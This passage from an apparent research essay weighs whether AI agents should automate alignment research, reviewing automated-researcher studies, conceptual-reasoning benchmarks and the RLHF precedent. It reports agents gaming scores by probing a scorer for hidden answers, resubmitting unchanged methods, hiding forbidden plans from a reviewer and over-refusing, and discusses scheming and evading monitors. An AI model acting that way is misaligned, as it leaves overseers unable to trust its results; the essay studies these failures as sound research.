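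The opposing view is that most of the progress will come from general ability. OpenAI found in 2023 that the average score of its neuron descriptions rose with the capability of the model writing them. It presented this as an advantage, since the method would improve as AI did, but it is also a reason to doubt that the skill can be advanced separately. Auditing agents depend even more on general skill, because they write code, form hypotheses and decide what to test next. The most successful tools in *AuditBench* relied on a model to generate varied prompts, and the tool-to-agent gap was largely due to the agents' poor judgement. An agent that overcame this would probably be a better researcher on any subject, including when running alignment experiments.

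Understanding a model's internals could also help developers improve it. The faulty training data behind the sudden switches to Russian was an ordinary quality problem, and fixing such problems improves the product. The July 2026 paper also derived a new training method from its findings. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations largely undid the improvement. Developers might use this method to strengthen useful problem-solving habits, though the paper's evidence concerns ethical behaviour.

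The tools that read activations look like good candidates for separate improvement, but the agents that use them look like much weaker ones. Finding faults in the training data does help capabilities, but probably only a little, because developers have many other ways to find them. The more serious doubt is about the oversight gain, which is large for some planted behaviours but was zero in the one close test on natural ones.

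## AI systems that carry out alignment research

An auditing agent that forms hypotheses and runs tests does part of a researcher's job, but its purpose is to help an overseer judge an existing model. An automated alignment researcher produces something new, such as a training method that makes models lie less, and reports how well it works. The overseer then has to judge that work too. If people cannot tell the automated researcher's good results from its bad ones, more research could make them less sure what to believe.

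### How people check alignment research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text or how often it cheats on a test. Ordinary experimental science is less clear-cut, because researchers must also judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. Further experiments can settle many disagreements about those judgments. Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is experimental science of this kind, and he cites the record of physics and biology as a reason for optimism about evaluating it.

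People cannot test conceptual research this way before they have to decide whether to rely on it. They can only think and argue about it, as philosophers do, and their disagreements often last a long time. Carlsmith's examples include the first proposals for debate and Google DeepMind's overall plan for technical safety. Work can leave this category, as debate did once researchers tested it with human judges.

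Carlsmith argues that automating the experimental work would greatly help automate the rest of alignment research. Many agents could run experiments on critique, interpretability and how models behave in new situations, and the results would give people better ways to evaluate conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build a trustworthy automated researcher without major conceptual advances. But he accepts that the case for trusting it would be partly conceptual, because someone must combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

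Bowkis and colleagues think combining experimental results into a safety judgment could go badly wrong even if every experiment is sound. Developers cannot safely release a powerful model to see whether it does harm, so researchers measure substitutes, such as honesty scores. They must then judge how much these reveal about the model's safety and how far the pieces of evidence depend on one another. Suppose, as an invented example, that four experiments each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous tendency. If the misses are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.16%. If the experiments always miss it together, the chance is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-run research to be more correlated than human research, because the agents share weights and training data.

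### Weak models teaching stronger ones

Anthropic researchers avoided most of these difficulties by choosing a problem with a single score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving AI agents the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model is available to label the training examples. The weak model stands in for human overseers, and the strong one for an AI system that knows more than they do. The score is the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers:

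(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 65% with the weak model's labels scores 0.25.

In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on it in parallel. They could propose ideas, write code, train models, share findings on a forum and submit predictions for scoring any number of times. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools, but no set procedure. In earlier trials, a fixed sequence of steps had made the agents rush untested ideas into full-scale training. Agents given the same starting point soon converged on a few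 ideas and made less progress.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, compared with about 110 for the two researchers if they worked eight-hour days. Because the agents could make unlimited submissions, some of their gain probably came from fitting the test questions.

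Results on tasks the agents had not been optimising are a better guide. Their best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human result. Another strong method scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

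The agents also raised their scores without solving the problem, in ways the researchers had not predicted. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others trained with many random starting values and kept the luckiest result. Agents also recovered hidden answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten for the whole project.

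Testing on unfamiliar data did not expose every shortcut. In mathematics and coding, some worked just as well on the harder test questions because the same patterns were present there. The researchers therefore let the agents optimise only on the chat task. They disqualified the dishonest entries they detected by inspecting the methods. Someone who saw only the scores might have mistaken these shortcuts for progress in supervising stronger models.

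### Ten alignment failures

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), was closer to the everyday work of making a model safe to release. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten common failures, including sycophancy, deception, invented claims and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, using a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each method they proposed was limited to about half an hour of training on one chip.

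The agents could not use benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Before training, they had to write a short paper describing the method, and they could not change the paper after seeing the result. Other models checked that the code obeyed the rules and matched the description.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these results, so an agent's method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. If a method closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 27%, but the geometric mean would be zero.

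The researchers also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. For deception, the agents optimised scores on parts of MASK, and the hidden test was a different benchmark that gives models other reasons to deceive. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods mostly reduced the bad behaviour in conversations run by an AI auditor, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

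These gains depended on the choice of benchmarks. When a team of agents optimised a single benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there but only 2.0% on a second benchmark, and it did worse than the untrained model on a third. Very high scores may also mean little, since the winning method for deception did no better with the AI auditor than one from the middle of the rankings. This comparison is only suggestive because it covered four methods for each of two failures.

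### Whether general capability stayed the same

Chen and colleagues tested whether each method damaged the model's general ability, using 300 MMLU questions, 200 grade-school mathematics problems and 200 prompts that check whether a model follows precise instructions. They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of the three tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

The tests had so few questions that a method could lose about 11 to 13 points and still pass. General knowledge held steady or improved for eight of the ten winning methods, but instruction-following fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if training had no real effect and the results were independent, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The winning methods therefore probably did make the models somewhat worse at following instructions.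 The published paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says the methods "largely" preserve capability and removes "reliably" from the earlier title.

A model can also easily look safer by refusing more requests. In a longer run on a model with 32 billion weights, the best permitted method scored 21.6 on a combined measure of ten failures. Another method scored much better, at 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun refusing too many harmless requests. Without that check, the agents would have delivered this less useful model.

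### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the ten failures, the researchers paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose training methods. Each had published on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea, which the researchers then implemented and tested. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

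This comparison heavily favours the agents. The agents could see each result and try again, while the people submitted an idea once. Their result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, while the people proposed about four ideas per failure. If all the methods were equally good, noise alone would put the best of 150 about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four about 1 above. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas.

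In a fairer test of human guidance, 30 new runs each started from one human idea, while in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that experienced people added little by choosing the starting idea, at least once people had supplied good benchmarks and the agents had read the published research.

After the runs, an automated monitor looked for cheating in the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' chains of thought, and found it in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, the agent imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed it. None of the cheating methods became a reported result. As Chen and colleagues note, though, these agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and an agent that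 hid its intentions better would be harder for this monitor to catch.

The researchers also tested whether a slightly weaker model could help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received only part of its usual alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% in an automated audit, against 72% for the released model. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so it gives little evidence about the model's behaviour elsewhere. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

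### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that had no benchmark to optimise. They gave the agents the main question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked the original authors to review the answers. One submission, with authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data.

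Each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own model use and additional credit for experiments. It could also ask AI reviewers for feedback. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed computing problems, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People intervened only to fix a software fault, extend the deadline and ask for a clearer rewrite. The original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

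The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but the agents did poorly once those ideas failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The agent working on tables tried several signals in small experiments and, when none worked, argued that no such signal would. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". The AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

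The AI reviews mentioned many of the same faults as the human experts, but mixed them with minor complaints, so the agents did not see which ones were fatal. Models judging altered research designs made a similar mistake when they named the right flaw but gave it too little weight. But the agents were fairly honest. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented results in the final papers.

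The study covers only two papers, so it cannot show how often agents would succeed. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without human help. However, the researchers released the reviews and many of the records so that others could check their judgement. They also repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software and saw most of the same failures, although this agent used up its model budget in about two days.

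Claude Opus 4.8 did the work in both the August study and Kirgis and colleagues' main experiments. In the August study, it received a score after each training run, so it could drop ideas that failed and try others. In the later experiments, it had to decide what would count as a good answer. The standards also differed, since a method can beat a few untested human ideas without being worth a conference paper. But the contrast fits Carlsmith's view that AI systems will automate research more easily when people can measure the results.

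### The research product and the skill behind it

The August study produced training methods that make a model less deceptive or sycophantic without making it much better at anything else. An overseer would want to advance such methods ahead of general ability. Because they add little general ability, they can be advanced separately, except that they also make the model worse at following instructions.

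The agents' skill in finding those methods is much harder to separate. They read papers, proposed training objectives, built datasets, wrote code and learned from failed experiments. More than half of their methods used ordinary training on example answers, and most of the others used standard techniques for teaching a model to prefer some answers to others. The same agents could search for ways to make the model a better programmer if they were given programming benchmarks instead of honesty benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments of this kind, including one in which agents beat a human baseline at finding faster ways to train a small language model.

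The April problem was even closer to capabilities research. A method that gets the best performance from a strong model using poor labels would help overseers who know less than the model. It would also help a company train a more capable model on tasks where good labels are scarce.

Raising this general skill would speed up both capabilities and alignment work, by amounts that depend on how much of each comes with a score. If agents make a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and leave the rest unchanged, the whole becomes

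1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times faster. Suppose agents work ten times faster on measurable tasks, which make up 80% of capabilities research but only 50% of alignment research. (The shares are invented.) Capabilities research would then move about 3.6 times faster and alignment research 1.8 times faster. A safety margin worth one year of progress at the old pace would be gone in about seven months.

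Developers could narrow this difference by making more of alignment research measurable. In the example, raising its measurable share from 50% to 80% would give the two kinds of research the same speed. Anthropic's researchers similarly conclude from the April results that trustworthy evaluations, rather than ideas, will be the scarce resource. A new test for deception adds much less to general research ability than a better research agent does, and it gives existing agents something useful to work on. But alignment research often lacks tests because nobody knows how to write them. Chen and colleagues expect some dangerous failures to appear only during days of independent work, so testing each attempted fix would take far longer than half an hour.

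Safety teams can also use agents that already exist. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $4 an hour to run in the August study, excluding the chips used for training. People without a more capable model could repeat the search for other measurable failures. For open-ended questions, they would need an agent that is better at judging when a research idea has failed, and developers would probably want that agent for capabilities research too.

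## The argument for advancing these skills early, premise by premise

Safety teams would like an agent that can tell when a research idea has failed, and so would the teams that build more capable models. Some researchers want to develop that kind of judgement early all the same, along with a few related skills. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI systems lack certain skills, and this limits how much safety work they can do.
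2. Some of these skills help safety work more than they help research in general.
3. AI companies will not develop them soon enough without a special effort.
4. Researchers can improve them without improving general research ability much.
5. The gain for safety outweighs any general speed-up that comes with it.

If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, the probability that all five are true would be about 33%. But the premises can each hold to a greater or lesser degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, a skill that hardly speeds up other research is worth advancing even if its safety benefit is modest.

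A critic who posted on LessWrong in 2026 disputes most of the five premises. The critic considers the strategy an unnecessary risk because safer projects look equally promising, but is not confident that it does net harm.

### The proposals

The most detailed proposal is Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Greenblatt and Stastny (February 2026). Deferring means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of making their successors safe, managing outside risks and choosing a strategy. Greenblatt and Stastny think deferring in a hurry would be very dangerous and would much prefer more time, but they expect that competition may leave developers little choice. In that case, they would defer to systems only slightly above the minimum ability the job requires, because more capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme, which means pretending to share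 their developers' aims while pursuing others.

Such a system might be good at AI research but bad at other parts of the job, so the capabilities they want include skill at messy conceptual tasks, at anticipating safety problems and at making strategic decisions when feedback is poor. A messy conceptual task is one where nobody can run a test and experts disagree, such as working out the overall strategy for handling AI risk. They would also like it to forecast well, be calibrated across many fields and avoid motivated reasoning.

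They guess that matching the judgement of top human experts would be enough, even though those experts disagree a great deal. They want AI systems to be able to take over safety work earlier, relative to when more dangerous abilities arrive. They would rather not speed up the dangerous abilities at all, but concede that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable".

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai hopes that AI systems good enough at strategy might realise that using AI to build ever more capable AI is too dangerous, and help people arrange a pause. Dai had previously wanted to improve AI systems' philosophical ability, but worries that this may be too hard. Strategy, like philosophy, gets little feedback from reality, but its goal is clearer and it builds on lower-level strategic skills that are easier to train.

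Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* lists five kinds of "artificial wisdom" that governments could encourage:

- forecasting and strategic foresight
- policy analysis and advice
- ethical deliberation, including ways to collect the views of many more people
- help in finding trades and treaties that benefit all sides
- rapid education for decision-makers and the public

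Governments could fund these with grants, prizes or advance purchase commitments. Only an international project would be allowed to do very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or producing other potentially catastrophic technologies. Forethought, a research organisation, accepts that companies might turn a permitted model into a forbidden one with a little extra training, but thinks the benefits could justify a small increase in danger.

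Researchers have gone furthest with conceptual reasoning, which is reasoning about questions that have no accessible right answer, as in philosophy. Chi Nguyen and two colleagues were first interested in how agents that cannot communicate might still cooperate by reasoning about one another. They wanted AI assistants for this work and came to believe that conceptual research would help many other parts of AI safety more than it would help capabilities. According to their project page on the funding site Manifund, they planned to improve models through fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and elicitation (getting more out of a model's existing abilities). They also planned to build a critic that writes good objections to philosophical arguments.

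The group, by then at Redwood Research, worked with Anthropic to produce a way of measuring the skill. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three benchmarks into a score from 0, for random guessing, to 100:

| Benchmark | Weight | What the model does | Estimated best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates the quality of 1,461 objections to 560 written positions | 85 |
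| ACCoRD | 20% | States probabilities and preferences, which must not contradict one another | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answers 407 questions in decision theory, for example about dealing with a copy of itself | About 100 |

On ACCoRD, a model contradicts itself if it gives one claim a 40% chance of being true but gives that claim and another a 50% chance of both being true. The LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts', according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Experts disagree, so even an ideal model would score about 85 on LMCA. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

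### Do missing skills limit safety work?

In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), a researcher on the mathematical and philosophical side of AI safety describes using the chatbots of the time. They were useful for programming because the researcher could keep pointing out problems until the code worked. On alignment, they produced "garbage" and mostly agreed with the researcher and summarised the researcher's points.

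Models are far better now, but the unevenness remains. Cooper and colleagues cite a METR report from early 2026 that found AI agents had significantly worse judgement than human experts but were exceptionally strong where progress was easy to check. The agents that spent six days on open-ended research questions, and whose papers the original authors rejected, fit the same description.

However, plenty of safety work does not need the missing skills. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, distinguishes automating a procedure that people have already designed from automating research itself. Current models can do much of the first kind of work, such as writing tests for bad behaviour, attacking a model to find its weaknesses and labelling its internal features. So the premise holds mainly for conceptual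 work and for judging open-ended research.

The LessWrong critic mainly objects that trust limits this work more than skill does. Suppose AI agents could do half of a safety team's tasks well, but the team trusts them with only 30%. Improving the agents until they can do 70% of the tasks well achieves nothing until the team trusts them with more. Current models are still sycophantic and sometimes dishonest, and the critic expects worse problems as training methods become more extreme. The critic also expects these skills to improve anyway as models become more capable, and concludes that working on alignment directly would help at least as much.

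Redwood Research partly agrees. Its proposal assumes somebody has dealt with scheming separately. It thinks that on the default path, slightly more of the risk comes from AI systems that are insufficiently aligned, wise or competent than from systems that scheme, but that for a careful developer with months to spare, scheming probably accounts for most of the remaining risk. The premise is therefore strongest for careless or hurried developers, who are also the least likely to pay for philosophical training data.

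People can also use a skilled model without trusting it, as long as they can check what it produces. A critic model that points out a hidden assumption in a safety argument is useful even if it has bad motives, because a person can check whether the argument makes that assumption. The trust objection applies fully to Dai's plan and to deference, where people would act on advice they could not check. Dai acknowledges this and warns that better strategy would help misaligned systems take over.

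### Do some skills help safety more than other research?

Capabilities researchers can usually test a new training method by running it and looking at the score, but someone judging whether an argument for releasing a dangerous system is sound has to reason it through. This is the best reason to believe that conceptual skill matters more for safety than for capabilities research. The METR finding supports it, since agents already do well at work that is easy to score.

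The LessWrong critic replies that the same weaknesses in AI systems hold back both alignment and capabilities research. The systems form unreliable beliefs, handle messy questions badly and fail when there is no right answer to learn from. These weaknesses matter for capabilities research because it involves choosing among many expensive experiments and interpreting ambiguous results. The critic grants that alignment probably needs more philosophical breakthroughs, but thinks reasoning without right answers is too important to both fields to be a good target.

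The experiments with open-ended questions provide some evidence for the critic's view. The question about tables of data had little to do with alignment, yet the agent working on it did about as badly as the one working on personas. A model with better research judgement would probably have done better on both.

The skills on Forethought's list differ considerably by this test. Finding a treaty that two governments would both accept, or teaching a minister how AI works, seems almost useless for designing a better model. Forecasting is a worse candidate, because a model that can predict which of ten experiments will succeed lets a capabilities team skip the other nine. The skills that most clearly seem to help with oversight but not capabilities are mostly those that help governments and the public respond to AI, whereas technical alignment research needs much the same judgement as other research.

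This also limits how far the premise can support Redwood Research's plan, whose target includes the ability to automate AI research. The plan adds conceptual judgement to a system that is already a strong researcher. Better judgement may speed up research the most in such a system, because the system can do nearly everything else.

### Will developers supply the skills anyway?

Redwood Research expects commercial pressure to produce a reasonable fraction of the progress on these skills, but not all of it. Customers want models that follow instructions and do fairly well on tasks that are hard to check, so companies need to build them. But companies can often get by with training on tasks that are easy to check and hoping the ability transfers. The market doesn't strongly reward good judgement on questions where mistakes take years to show. Companies may also dislike the results, since an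 honest model with sound judgement might tell their staff that the company was being reckless.

The trend in the scores is less favourable to the premise. Cooper and colleagues found that conceptual reasoning scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of slowing. Epoch AI's general capability index also rose linearly over about the same period, by 14 points a year. The two scales are not comparable, but general progress seems to have improved conceptual reasoning too. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA scores will start to reach their ceiling in about a year, so a special effort to advance conceptual reasoning may speed it up by only months.

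However, the two kinds of score do not match perfectly. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash did best among their companies' models on many outside benchmarks but not on the conceptual index. Companies can evidently change the balance of skills at least a little, possibly without trying. The index also does not yet test whether a model can produce its own good arguments, and most of it is based on agreement with a few experts, so a model could get the top score and still be unable to produce an important new idea.

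Strategy may need even less help. One reader of Dai's post expected strategic competence mostly to follow general capability, and thought deliberate work would matter more for showing that AI advice is trustworthy. Dai's reason for expecting strategy to be easier than philosophy also supports this view. If strategic competence grows out of skills that companies already train, they will probably develop much of it themselves.

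The value of acting early then depends on how soon dangerous abilities arrive. If AI research becomes fully automated within a few years, a six-month lead in judgement could determine whether people have useful AI advice when they most need it, but the lead will hardly matter if full automation is decades away.

### Philosophy as the hardest test of separability

Philosophy is a hard case for advancing skills separately because it is so broad. The critic concedes that philosophical ability is less useful for automating AI research than many other skills, but doubts that a model can be good at philosophy without being good at messy thinking in general.

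Training on LMCA's ratings, for example, would be an obvious way to improve conceptual reasoning. The experts rated each objection partly on its centrality, strength and correctness, so a model trained on these ratings would practise telling a fatal objection from a minor one. The agents in the open-ended research experiment lacked this ability when they read their AI reviews. If training on decision theory and ethics taught a model to weigh objections in general, it would probably make the model a better machine-learning researcher too.

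Nobody seems to have run this experiment, so the evidence has to come from nearby cases:

| What researchers trained or changed | What else changed |
|---|---|
| Logic problems | Scores on unrelated mathematics benchmarks rose |
| Judging solutions to mathematics problems, in small models | Solving improved about as much as after training to solve |
| Honesty, caution and similar traits, in 5% of the reinforcement learning data | Science and software scores rose |
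| Mathematics questions with images, using a verifier | Scores on a benchmark of many subjects fell slightly |
| A small edit to weights so that a model resisted orders to lie | Text prediction barely changed |

The critic cites the result on logic problems, which is the closest to the question because it concerns reasoning. However, logic and mathematics both have definite answers and reward long, careful reasoning, so transfer between them is not very surprising. Philosophy is further from machine learning than logic is from mathematics. The result on judging solutions is more worrying for the premise, since rating arguments is also a form of judging.

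The two cases without transfer only weakly support advancing philosophy. The model trained on mathematics with images did worse elsewhere, which shows that gains don't always spread, but the training taught it nothing about weighing evidence in general. The edit that reduced lying changed a disposition, and probably not the model's ability to reason.

Redwood Research's suggestions rely on transfer. It proposes training on forecasting, on games where the player is unsure how the world works, and on some kinds of research taste, because these can be scored and draw on the same judgement as unscorable questions. It also suggests testing which kinds of training transfer best to the target skill and scaling those up, and it expects substantial transfer between different types of training by the time deference is possible. Such transfer would help in teaching philosophy through forecasting, but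 the same method may also improve judgement in machine-learning research.

The critic argues that elicitation can also advance other skills, though it seems safer because it may leave the weights alone. The instruction to "think step by step" looked like a harmless way to get a model to reflect, but it worked on a wide range of tasks, and the critic credits it with motivating the training methods behind reasoning models. A good way of eliciting philosophy may likewise elicit better research plans, and others could copy it from a short description.

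Developers could avoid some of this by improving what a model knows about philosophy instead of how it reasons. A model with a complete record of the arguments about a problem, including unpublished ones, could warn a researcher that somebody had already refuted a proposal. This knowledge would be almost no use to a capabilities team, but it would not give the model the judgement that Redwood Research wants.

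### The example that would change the critic's mind

The LessWrong critic says it would count against this view if someone advanced a narrow ability in a language model without a more general mechanism behind it that others could use elsewhere.

Narrow AI abilities exist. Forethought points to chess and Go programs, which are superhuman at their game and can do nothing else. But these programs are not language models, and they learned from millions of games with clear winners. Philosophy has no similar set of examples to learn from, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether anyone could build a superhuman adviser on ethics.

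Activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's internal numbers, come closer. Their training is specific to an input that ordinary users don't supply, and they made an auditing agent far more successful at detecting some planted behaviours. Someone might reuse the training method to teach models to read other unusual data, but that would not obviously help the models do research. The critic could fairly reply that researchers have not checked whether oracles improve at other tasks.

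Building tests for AI systems is another skill that might be advanced early. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, an essay by a member of Apollo Research, speculates that this skill is much narrower than general AI research and easier to write down as a procedure. Specialised systems might then maintain millions of good tests at least one generation before AI could automate research as a whole. The essay expects automated attacks on models to be narrower too, because the goal is clear. Both are predictions, and the tests could become training targets for more capable agents.

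These examples weaken the critic's general claim but not the objection about philosophy. Each involves a definite task, and the first two have answers that someone can check. The skills that proponents most want to advance early have neither a definite task nor a checkable answer, which is why AI systems are bad at them.

### What happened with RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example of alignment work that also raised capability. Alignment researchers developed it partly to make models do what people want when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. It made models much more useful, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

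Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, has defended that research. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which criticises this kind of reasoning, quotes his defence. He argued that RLHF was not then very important to companies' results, since training on example answers worked nearly as well and other quick fixes dealt with many obvious problems. As RLHF became more important, it also became more certain that somebody else would have developed it. In general, he expected incidental capabilities progress from safety research to be "a small part of total progress".

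The post replies that research, like a market, becomes efficient only when well-informed people compete hard. An idea that looks inevitable in hindsight may have gone untried for years. This is hard to settle for RLHF, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the safety researchers.

If others would have developed a method such as RLHF anyway, developing it early did less good as well as less harm. A two-year lead gives the world two extra years of both the safety benefits and the capabilities benefits, while a two-week lead gives it almost nothing of either. Anyone defending such work has to show that the safety benefit of being early lasts longer than the capabilities benefit. For example, researchers might have used the extra two years to learn how training on human ratings leads models to mislead people, and that knowledge would still be useful after everybody had the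 method.

The critic finds a similar tension in today's proposals. Some supporters say that conceptual reasoning is easy to improve because companies neglect it, and also that companies have already made the easy gains in capability. These claims can't both be true if conceptual reasoning overlaps with capability. Supporters can deny the overlap, but then they face the separability problem again. They can also argue that the neglected gains are worth little to companies, which is more plausible for treaty-making than for judging research ideas.

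The precedent suggests a distinction between methods and data. RLHF works for any behaviour people can compare, so it was bound to be useful outside alignment, while a collection of expert ratings on arguments about decision theory is much harder to reuse. Researchers who want to limit the general speed-up could therefore put their effort into data about safety questions and use training methods that companies already have.

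### Does the gain outweigh the speed-up?

In the earlier example of automated research, agents do measurable tasks ten times faster. These tasks make up 80% of capabilities research and 50% of alignment research, and the developer starts with a one-year safety margin. Now suppose that better judgement also doubles the speed of the unmeasurable tasks.

| Effect of better judgement | Speed of capabilities research | Speed of alignment research | Time until the margin is gone | Alignment work done by then, at the old pace |
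|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 times | 1.8 times | 7 months | 1.0 years |
| Doubles the speed of unmeasurable tasks in both fields | 5.6 times | 3.3 times | 5 months | 1.5 years |
| Doubles it in alignment research only | 3.6 times | 3.3 times | 4 years | 14 years |

When judgement improves in both fields, alignment research gains proportionally more than capabilities research, as supporters predict. The margin still disappears sooner, because capabilities research was already faster and gains more in absolute terms. The developer gets 50% more alignment research done before the margin is gone, but everyone has about six weeks less time. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the extra research or the extra time would do more to keep people safe.

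Six weeks matter a great deal to projects that AI cannot speed up. The critic's examples are campaigning for a pause, raising money for a promising alignment method and developing technology to verify how much computing power each country uses. Some research also has steps that can't start until the previous one is finished. For people doing this work, anything that shortens the time available is a loss, even if it makes AI researchers more productive.

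Redwood Research answers that capable, well-aligned AI systems could themselves gain time by advising governments, negotiating with rivals and publishing safety methods. It tentatively guesses that, with a good start, such systems would have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead. That would make an early start very valuable, but the estimate assumes that the systems are not scheming and already have good judgement, which are the hardest things to achieve.

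Dai's plan also depends on AI systems helping people arrange a pause to gain time. The critic doubts that better persuasion or strategy would make a pause more likely. AI companies have the most computing power and may keep their best models private, so they could argue for their own position more effectively than campaigners could argue against it. A publicly available AI adviser would reduce this advantage only if it were about as good as the companies' private models.

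The last row of the table shows how much depends on separability. If better judgement helped only alignment research, the margin would last about four years instead of seven months. If it also sped up unmeasurable capabilities tasks by 10%, the margin would last about two years. The numbers are invented, but even a small speedup to capabilities research can remove much of the benefit. A project that claims to advance one skill selectively therefore needs to measure its effect on other research early.

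The critic suggests that people doing this work invite others to criticize their plans, publicly unless the idea itself is dangerous, and decide in advance how they will handle risky findings. A project could combine this with the comparison of paired models by training one copy on the skill and agreeing beforehand to withhold the method if that copy's research ability rose by more than a set amount. An independent group could make that commitment most easily, because an AI company that found a way to improve its models' research would have a strong reason to use it.
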